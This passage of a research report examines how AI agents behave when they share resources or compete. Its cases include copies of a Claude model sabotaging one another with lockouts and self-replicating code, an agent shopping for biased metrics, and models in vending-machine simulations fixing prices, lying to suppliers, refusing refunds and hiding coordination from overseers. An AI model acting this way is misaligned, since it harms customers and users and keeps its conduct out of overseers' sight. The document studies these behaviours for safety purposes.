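Some of the evidence that it does comes from public-goods games, in which agents pay into a shared project instead of taking from a shared stock. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a four-player version. Each player chooses once whether to give its money to a project that doubles it and divides the total equally among all four. A player therefore gets back only half of what it gives, although the group as a whole gets back double. The table shows how often models gave in 100 trials.

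| Models | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Different models can differ in more than how much they reason. The Claude row compares one model with reasoning off and on, and shows a small drop. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its rate of giving fell to 33% with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote those steps, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have introduced some of the selfishness it measured.

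*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game with seven players and 15 rounds. Players could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens a round, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Yet o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more: 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run.

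The link is weaker still in more recent models. In *CoopEval*, where the prompt told agents to maximise their own points, recent models almost always refused to cooperate in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they used extended reasoning. The same models often cooperated when cooperating earned them more points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 in one-off games, 0.59 when the game was repeated and 0.80 when agents could sign contracts to pay one another. They mostly justified their choices by their own gain, even when they cooperated.

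This suggests that reasoning helps an agent find the move that the game rewards most, which in a one-off public-goods game is to give nothing. But reasoning models can also fail to cooperate when cooperation would earn them more. When Li and Shirado repeated their game for ten rounds, groups of o1 agents earned 740 points on average and groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. The o1 agents were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so they may have treated each round as the last.

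Reasoning had mixed effects on shared stocks. High reasoning effort greatly reduced depletion of the energy reserve for Gemini but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. When Rehm's lake could feed only four of the five members, extended reasoning raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%, but the agents had removed members in all 11 successful runs. Giving the community's treasury a reserve of 100 units raised success by the same amount, and ten of the 11 communities that succeeded this way kept all five members.

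Cooperation can also break down without extended reasoning. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning switched off, cooperated 99% of the time when it could recall one past round and 25% when it could recall 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 100% of the time in both cases.

### A queue with 2.4 million requests

Computer systems have shared resources too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a team of agents that draws on a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Another example is the job queues from the first section, which Anthropic's agents flooded by asking for a slot 30 times a second. In the run with 2.4 million requests, 117 jobs were accepted, about one for every 20,500 requests.

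If a free slot goes to whoever asks next, each agent has an incentive to ask more often. An agent that asks 30 times a second will get about 30 of every 31 slots against a rival that asks once a second. If the rival also asks 30 times a second, each gets half the slots, as they would if both asked once a second, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests.

Unlike the lake, a queue recovers as soon as the agents stop. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted, so 117 may have been close to its limit. If so, the agents wasted a huge number of requests but lost few jobs. Anthropic treats the flood as a case of copies of one model making the same choice at once, and suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing. It adds that this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

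### Three copies with conflicting orders

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents goals they could not all achieve. It started three copies of a Claude model and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and at first none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

The agents soon sabotaged one another. They locked each other out of the machine, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of the code as self-replicating malware.

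Each agent had a harmless task, but to each one the others' work looked like an attack. An agent that had installed its Rust version might return to find TypeScript running and its own program gone. All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. If an agent then set up a program to keep restoring its own version, that program would undo the others' work and lead them to the same assumption.

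Some models treat others as rivals even when they have nothing to compete for. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another at no cost, yet those that cooperated poorly treated sharing information as a negotiation. Their private reasoning indicated that they withheld information deliberately rather than out of confusion, although a model's stated reasons may only rationalise its choice.

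Anthropic sorted its episodes by how they ended: one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access; all but one agent gave up; all three accepted a truce; or the agents never settled. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Agents reached a truce when they realised the others were following conflicting orders and not being hostile. Many then apologised in notes left with the code, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide. Anthropic suspects newer models do this more often because they are better at considering what others want and how they will react. That explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

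Greater ability also made it easier for agents to use force. In some episodes, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The 98% figure covers how episodes ended, so it presumably includes some of these. One Mythos Preview agent thought cutting off the others would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. An agent that reasons this way may use force to stop the damage and only afterwards find out what the others were trying to do.

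### What a truce can cost the users

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute by running the same performance tests on each language's version and letting the winner take over the program. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

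If three different people had given those orders, two of them would have been overruled without being consulted. Anthropic counts these contests as truces, along with the episodes in which agents stopped and asked a person. Asking is much better for the users, because the orders conflicted and only a person could say which one mattered most. An agent can also do it without making a deal with the others.

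Developers can't solve this simply by making agents more loyal to their instructions. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that overeager agents may turn small mistakes in their instructions into serious conflicts. But agents that give up their own task too easily are also dangerous. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to one another before the Hugging Face hack. An agent willing to abandon its user's instructions to avoid conflict could do the same in a market, where sellers avoid conflict by keeping prices high.

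### How much of this would happen in real use?

Some of this behaviour has already appeared outside experiments. Willis and colleagues cite the crawlers that AI companies use to collect training data, which sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment with conflicting orders, but gives no details.

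The experiments leave out protections that many real systems have. A computer system usually has an owner who can limit each user, whereas a lake may have nobody in charge. A cap of one request a second per agent would have prevented the flood in the job queue even if the agents didn't cooperate, as long as they couldn't get around it by opening more accounts. In the experiment with conflicting orders, all three agents had enough control over the machine to lock the others out, and no person stepped in for four hours. Giving only one agent permission to replace the program would have avoided most of the fight. Companies that give agents broad permissions to save time are closer to Anthropic's set-up.

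The rates also depend heavily on wording. Rehm found that adding a single sentence could raise agents' approval from 2.5% to 91% for a law that would remove them. A survival rate from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do with another company's instructions.

Most of these experiments also used copies of one model, but real systems will often include agents from different developers. When Li and Shirado put two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents in the same repeated game, GPT-4o at first cooperated 95% of the time and o1 20%. The o1 agents then became somewhat more cooperative and the GPT-4o agents much less cooperative, until the group cooperated less than half the time. Mythos 5 made its truces with copies of itself, and a model that keeps fighting might not accept a truce.

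## Does competition push agents towards dishonesty?

Competition can lower agents' standards without anyone choosing to lower them, if agents with lower standards win more business and others copy them. For example, shops keep the sales agent that sells most, and developers train new models on the answers that users liked. Both practices can favor exaggeration even if the shops and developers don't want it or notice it.

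### How exaggeration spreads

Suppose many agents sell similar phone cases. Agents that exaggerate start with 1% of the market, and their business grows 6% faster each round than that of honest agents. The ratio of exaggerating to honest business starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.06 each round, so the two are equal when 1.06ᵗ = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.06 ≈ 78.9. After 79 rounds, the exaggerating agents have more than half the market.

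| Round | Exaggerating agents' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 40 | 9% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 79 | 50% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 120 | 92% |

For the first 40 rounds, someone who checked a few sellers at random would probably find little wrong. Starting with fewer exaggerating agents would not help much, since with 0.1% of the market instead of 1%, they would pass half only 40 rounds later. Once nearly everyone exaggerates, the sellers have no advantage over one another and customers can't trust any of them. But a seller that returns to honesty still loses market share, so the exaggeration continues.

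A penalty can reverse this. Suppose a seller that exaggerates also loses 8% of its business each round through fines, returned goods and customers who don't come back. The exaggerating agents now fall 2% behind each round, and their share shrinks whatever its starting size. Any loss above 6% has this effect, but a small margin works slowly. At 2% a round, the exaggerating agents would take 228 rounds to fall from half the market back to 1%.

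The penalty can work even if customers catch only one in ten exaggerating agents each round, but the agents they catch must then lose more than 60% of their business.

### Tuning models to win customers, votes and attention

The 6% in this example is only an assumption. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how much models gain when developers tune them to win over an audience, and how much more often they then deceive it. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. The tuning worked as follows:

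1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article, with some reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated people read both. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, each with a different personality, and each writes down some thoughts and picks a message.
3. The researchers train the model to reproduce the message that most of them preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other.

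This method is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou tried their own variant, text feedback, which also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of each message. It gave somewhat larger gains on average.

They then compared the tuned and untuned models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two. These are the results for text feedback:

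| Task and model | Wins against the untuned model | False messages before tuning | False messages after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look starker by reporting relative changes. For example, it describes a rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% as a 188.6% increase. For sales and elections, it also pairs a gain from one model or method with a harm from another.

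Some of these changes are very small. If the researchers checked one pitch per product, Llama's false sales pitches rose from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise in disinformation on the social media task is too large to be chance. But Llama won more attention on the same task while spreading less disinformation, so agents don't always need to spread more falsehoods to win an audience.

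The tuned models probably won mainly for some reason other than falsehood, perhaps livelier writing. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were false rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if all of those extra false pitches had won their comparisons instead of half, Llama's win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, and it rose by 5.9. GPT-4o may have missed some false claims, but it would have had to miss a great many to account for the difference. A developer who filtered out the false pitches could therefore probably keep nearly all the extra sales. Without a filter, false claims can still spread alongside whatever customers like.

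El and Zou tested whether real people shared the simulated customers' taste by showing participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untuned Llama and one from the version tuned with text feedback. Participants preferred the tuned version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). If every customer chose between two randomly picked sellers with the same preference, tuned sellers would grow 12–14% faster than untuned ones, about twice the rate in the phone-case example.

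This supports the claim that tuning makes pitches more attractive, but it doesn't show how false pitches would fare in a real market. One tuned pitch described a smartwatch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A real buyer who opened the parcel and found a different material might return the case and leave a bad review. Neither the simulated customers nor the human participants received any products.

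Competition also plays a smaller part in the experiment than the paper implies. During tuning, both messages come from the same model, and a monopolist could use the same procedure to tune its advertisements for clicks. The experiment shows what happens when developers reward persuasion, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so.

### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena puts agents in direct competition for much longer. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, based it on a solo test described in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers can demand refunds at any time. According to the prompt, the company will judge the agent "solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

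In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the company's work, quotes a harsher prompt from the tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Under that prompt, only the most profitable agents would keep operating after a year, and the others would be shut down.

The agents' conduct varied a great deal between models. Andon Labs published most of these results in 2026, and the right-hand column includes conduct from solo runs:

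| Model | Price-fixing in the Arena | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel | Lied to suppliers and about paying refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted offers to collude | No such lies reported |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an offer | Quoted real prices to suppliers |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games | Lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six games | Paid $8.54 in refunds over six games |
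| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |

The last three rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers four games that those models played against one another in September. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. That is a sharp change from Opus 5, but the two models faced different rivals, so some of the difference may reflect how willing those rivals were to collude.

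The earlier cartels hurt customers in familiar ways. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6's cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.6 also deceived the rivals it was colluding with by steering them towards expensive suppliers.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.10 by Fisher's exact test). Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, but a larger share of its emails proposed coordination, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain its cartels.

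In one game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model set its limits by how easily others could detect an act, rather than by how much harm it would do. This would fit the incentive to hide coordination from an overseer, but one model's behaviour in one set of simulations is weak evidence.

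### Breaking a promise to a cartel

Agents that collude against customers can also cheat one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the July tests, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

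Undercutting the others by a cent was tempting because it could nearly triple Sol's earnings. If the three had split the customers equally at $2.15, each would have earned a third of 65 cents, or about 22 cents, for every bottle sold at the location. By taking every customer at $2.14, Sol would earn 64 cents per bottle.

When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the agents' management and demanded a penalty. Management answered every email by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* treats this as a warning to companies, since reporting misconduct is pointless if no one can act on the report. Over the six games, Opus broke 11 truces, the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one.

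Sol's promise was dishonest, but breaking it was good for customers. If the agents had always kept their word to one another, the price would have stayed at $2.15 or higher. Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds are different because they take money from people outside the group of sellers.

### Lies without a rival

Many of the lies that Andon Labs reports come from solo runs, where there was no rival machine to beat. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another solo run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices.

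Even without a rival, an instruction to maximise a bank balance can be enough to produce this kind of dishonesty, at least in a model already inclined to lie for profit. Training seems to be one source of that inclination. Anthropic found that this conduct disappeared in one of its models when it removed certain business and adversarial training. This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of models that differ in many ways, though the result may not hold for other models. Competition could also encourage dishonesty before agents meet in a market, because developers compete to sell capable business agents, and training that rewards profit may teach deception along with skill.

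Agents may also behave differently because they suspect that the customers are not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that its successor, Fable 5.2, recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it. Fable 5.2 interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it finished 12th. A model that suspects a test might cheat more than it would in a real shop, because it believes nobody gets hurt, or cheat less, because it expects somebody to read its emails.

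### When honesty pays

A seller that depends on returning customers has a reason to treat them well. At the Sol cartel's prices, a machine earns 65 cents on a bottle it sells for $2.15. Refusing to refund a bad bottle saves $2.15, the profit on 3.3 bottles, so the machine loses money if the refusal drives away a customer who would have bought at least four more. A machine in an office would usually be better off giving the refund. The Arena machines stood on a busy tourist street, where few customers would have come back anyway.

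The simulation may not reward treating customers well. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that determine sales, but not how the machine treated earlier customers. If reputation has no effect on sales, refusing refunds saves money without reducing later sales. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6's own end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

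Even so, the most dishonest agents haven't always won. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its five Arena games and finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never joined one. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and in September it had the highest solo score, at $15,515. But GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers, came second with $14,428 and won three of its four Arena games. These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so the rankings don't show how much an agent gains by lying. Running the same model twice in the same market, once with lying ruled out, would be more informative.

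Checking claims can make a lie unprofitable even when the two parties will never meet again. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented price could have asked for an invoice. Buyers who use agents could make such checks routine, because an agent can compare a pitch with a product's specifications in seconds. But some claims remain hard to check. For example, one of El and Zou's tuned models reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had said at least 78, and few readers would discover the difference.

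Reputation also works only if a seller has to keep the same name. An agent that can open a new shop under a new name every month leaves its bad reviews behind, and software can open shops easily. A threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents weakens the effect of reputation further, because an agent with lower profits gains little from the trust of customers it won't be there to serve.

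Honesty should therefore win where buyers soon discover a false claim, can tell who made it and would have bought again if it had been true. Dishonesty has the advantage where buyers purchase only once, nobody can check the claims or sellers can change their names. There is little evidence from real agent businesses to test this. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents start businesses with real money, but in December 2026 the businesses on display had made between zero and four sales each, all at a loss.

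Tools that reward honesty can also help cartels. Sol's partners would have been less likely to trust it if they could have checked whether it had kept earlier agreements. A public record of kept promises would protect a supplier from a buyer that doesn't pay, but it would also help price-fixers choose reliable partners. Limiting the record to dealings with customers and suppliers would avoid most of that problem.

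## How does similarity among agents turn one error into many?

If shops keep whichever sales agent sells most, many of them may end up with the same one. Suppose 100 shops use agents that each make a serious pricing mistake on 1% of days. That averages one mistake a day, however similar the agents are. If the agents err independently, more than five shops make a mistake on the same day only about once in five years. If the agents are identical and face the same situation, all 100 shops make the mistake together on one day in 100, and none do on the other days.

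Researchers call dependence on the same or similar models, data or instructions a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

### Why adding agents stops helping

Suppose several agents estimate the value of a house, and a buyer averages their estimates. Each agent's error is zero on average and has variance σ², which measures how widely the errors spread. Any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* estimates then has an error with variance

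σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

This result comes from adding the *n* variances, each equal to σ², and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between ordered pairs of agents, each equal to ρσ², then dividing the sum by *n*².

We can treat each error as the sum of a part that all the agents share, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that agent, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging *n* estimates divides the variance of the agent-specific part by *n*, because those errors mostly cancel, but leaves the shared part unchanged. The variance of the average therefore never falls below ρσ², however many agents the buyer consults.

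With 100 agents and σ = 1, the variance is 0.01 if ρ is 0, but 0.3 + 0.7/100 = 0.307 if ρ is 0.3. A million agents would only bring it down to 0.3. The last column of the table shows how many independent agents would give the same variance as the 100 similar ones. This number is *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], which cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation | Variance of the average of 100 | Equivalent independent agents |
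|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.604 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 1.1 |

### Copies of one model

Copies of a model can make the same choice even when they have a huge number of options. The 18 identical branch names in Anthropic's game-building experiment came from agents that had all started at the same moment. In a writing workshop where agents could write about any subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

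The habit that produced duplicate names did more harm in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents all defected at once. Two agents that each defect in 10% of rounds will both defect in only 1% of rounds if they act independently, but in 10% if they always pick the same rounds.

Anthropic didn't give people the same tasks, so these examples don't show how much more alike the agents were than people would have been. It also expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

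### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance.

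*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Guneet Kohli, 2026) reports how often nine models from seven families made the same errors on tasks such as judging whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. On the main task, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Across three tasks, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people.

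The comparison somewhat favours people because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake shared by most people would have counted as correct.

Other measurements vary widely. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* had small models make rough numerical estimates.

In that 2026 study, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. At 0.59, thirty estimates from different models provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.90 among eight models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

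Some correlations also exaggerate how alike models are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast 568 yes-or-no events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Each error was the model's forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome of each event was the same for every model, so two forecasters who independently picked numbers near 50% would also have had highly correlated errors.

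Choosing a partner whose errors are less correlated doesn't help much if that partner is also less accurate. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.8%, of false claims. An equally accurate partner with a correlation of 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%, but if that partner accepted 25% of false claims, the figure would be 9.5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 real models. With one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity, choosing partners from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false answers fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

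Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a whole group fails at once. Three models could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of questions. But if either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, and the four possible combinations are equally likely, all three are wrong on 25% of questions, even though the correlations are still zero.

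In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Some of the 17 may reflect a faulty answer key or grading program, which would count against every model at once. In another test, at least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions when Chen removed the options. Agents usually work without answer options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all agents fail together.

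More capable models tend to make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after controlling for shared developers and designs. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the trading decisions of seven models, once each model's response to the gap between a share's price and its true value is removed. Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company made more similar errors. Ross and colleagues found no clear effect of sharing a company, though seven models are too few to rule one out.

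### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

A monoculture can do harm even when the shared tool is more accurate than what it replaces and nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with software that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

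Suppose a recruiter's first choice is worth 8 to a firm on average and the second choice 5, while the software's are worth 9 and 6. Two recruiters make the same first choice 25% of the time, and a recruiter and the software do so 40% of the time. For simplicity, assume that the averages are the same whether or not the choices match.

If both firms use recruiters, the one that hires first gets 8. The other gets its own first choice 75% of the time, so it averages 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 7.25. Since each firm is equally likely to go first, each averages about 7.6. If both use the software, the second firm never gets its first choice, so the firms get 9 and 6 and average 7.5. The table also shows what happens when they choose differently, with firm A's average first:

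| | B uses a recruiter | B uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| A uses a recruiter | 7.6, 7.6 | 7.4, 8.4 |
| A uses the software | 8.4, 7.4 | 7.5, 7.5 |

The firms face another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better with the software whether or not the other uses it, so both adopt it and both hire slightly worse people than before.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate software that creates this trap. They assume that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. They also assume that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. Shared software can also leave both firms better off. If its second choice in the example were worth 7 instead of 6, both firms would gain by using it, averaging 8.

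The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Firms hired the least suitable people when they all used one randomly chosen model, and the most suitable when they used the latest models from different AI companies. The latest models made more similar errors than a random mix of models did, so accuracy mattered more than variety. Applicants who found jobs got the ones they liked best when all firms used the same model, because a favoured applicant received several offers and could choose.

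When firms screen applicants with similar language models, more applicants can end up with no interview at any firm. If 20 firms each interview a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3% get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If all 20 firms used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%.

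### A simulated rush to sell

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage many people's savings. Each client's agent forms views on 20 American stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades, and the trades move prices. Kohli calibrated the model with real data, including 33 years of share returns, but the agents follow fixed rules and don't run on language models. The results therefore describe a simulation rather than an observed crisis.

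As with the house estimates, adding more agents reduces the variation in their average view only to a certain level. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' views is specific to each client. Of the rest, 48% is common to all AI companies' models and 52% is specific to one company's. One company has about 80% of chatbot use, so two random clients use the same company's model with probability 0.66. The average correlation between two agents' views is therefore 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49. Millions of agents are then equivalent to about two independent investors, and dividing the clients among a huge number of companies would raise that number only to 3.5.

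Agents that sell when prices fall can also amplify the fall. Suppose each 1% fall makes them sell enough to push prices down by another κ%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to 1 + κ + κ² + …, or 1/(1 − κ) percent. The total is 2% if κ is 0.5 and 5% if κ is 0.8. If κ is 1, the selling never stops. In Kohli's main model, κ stays small because each further sale moves the price less than the one before. Even without that effect, and with every agent using an automatic selling rule, the estimate of κ reached only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger.

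In the model, agents selling at the same moment is therefore a greater danger than agents responding to one another's sales. Kohli measured severe sell-offs by the size of five-day fall that the agents cause, or exceed, only 1% of the time. When agents controlled 5% of the market, that fall was about 1.4%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large when agents checked risk daily and sold at once as when they held the same views but reviewed each client monthly, on staggered dates.

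Dependence on one company's model did not make these market-wide sell-offs worse. An agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it, so agents with the same opinions mostly move money between stocks. Shared automatic selling rules are more dangerous to the whole market because a rule that sells when prices become volatile, or when a client has lost 15%, cuts holdings of every stock at once.

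Concentration matters much more when an error affects one company's model than when it affects every model. When Kohli gave false bad news to the model that served 80% of clients, the market fell by 1.05%. The same news given to one of ten equally popular models caused a fall of 0.19%. When every model received the news, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether or not one model dominated.

Kohli then tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market. The last column shows the yearly change in clients' returns after adjusting for risk and trading costs:

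| Remedy | Change in severe sell-offs | Change for clients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular models | No clear change | +0.03 |
| Large random variations in agents' views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Varying the settings of the selling rules | −52% | −0.02 |
| Capping agents' trading on heavy days | −35% | 0.00 |
| Slower trades, varied settings and a cap | −63% | +0.36 |

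Random variations reduced the similarity between agents but made them trade far more, which cost clients money. The combined remedy neither raised nor lowered clients' returns reliably. A cap used alone restricted trading on about 15% of days, but when combined with slower trades and varied settings, it did so on fewer than 1%. Varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, and slower trading for rules that respond to losses.

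Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents added. Agents with 10% of the market would have made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. They would have made the 2008 crash about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and began buying back before the bottom. The model doesn't include investors who might spot the agents' selling and either buy at low prices or sell ahead of it and make the fall worse. Nobody yet has data on how much such agents trade, so the 5% and 10% shares are only scenarios.

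### When similarity helps

Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. The driving models in the first section blocked emergency vehicles because they had learned different conventions. Copies of one model would probably have pulled over to the same side.

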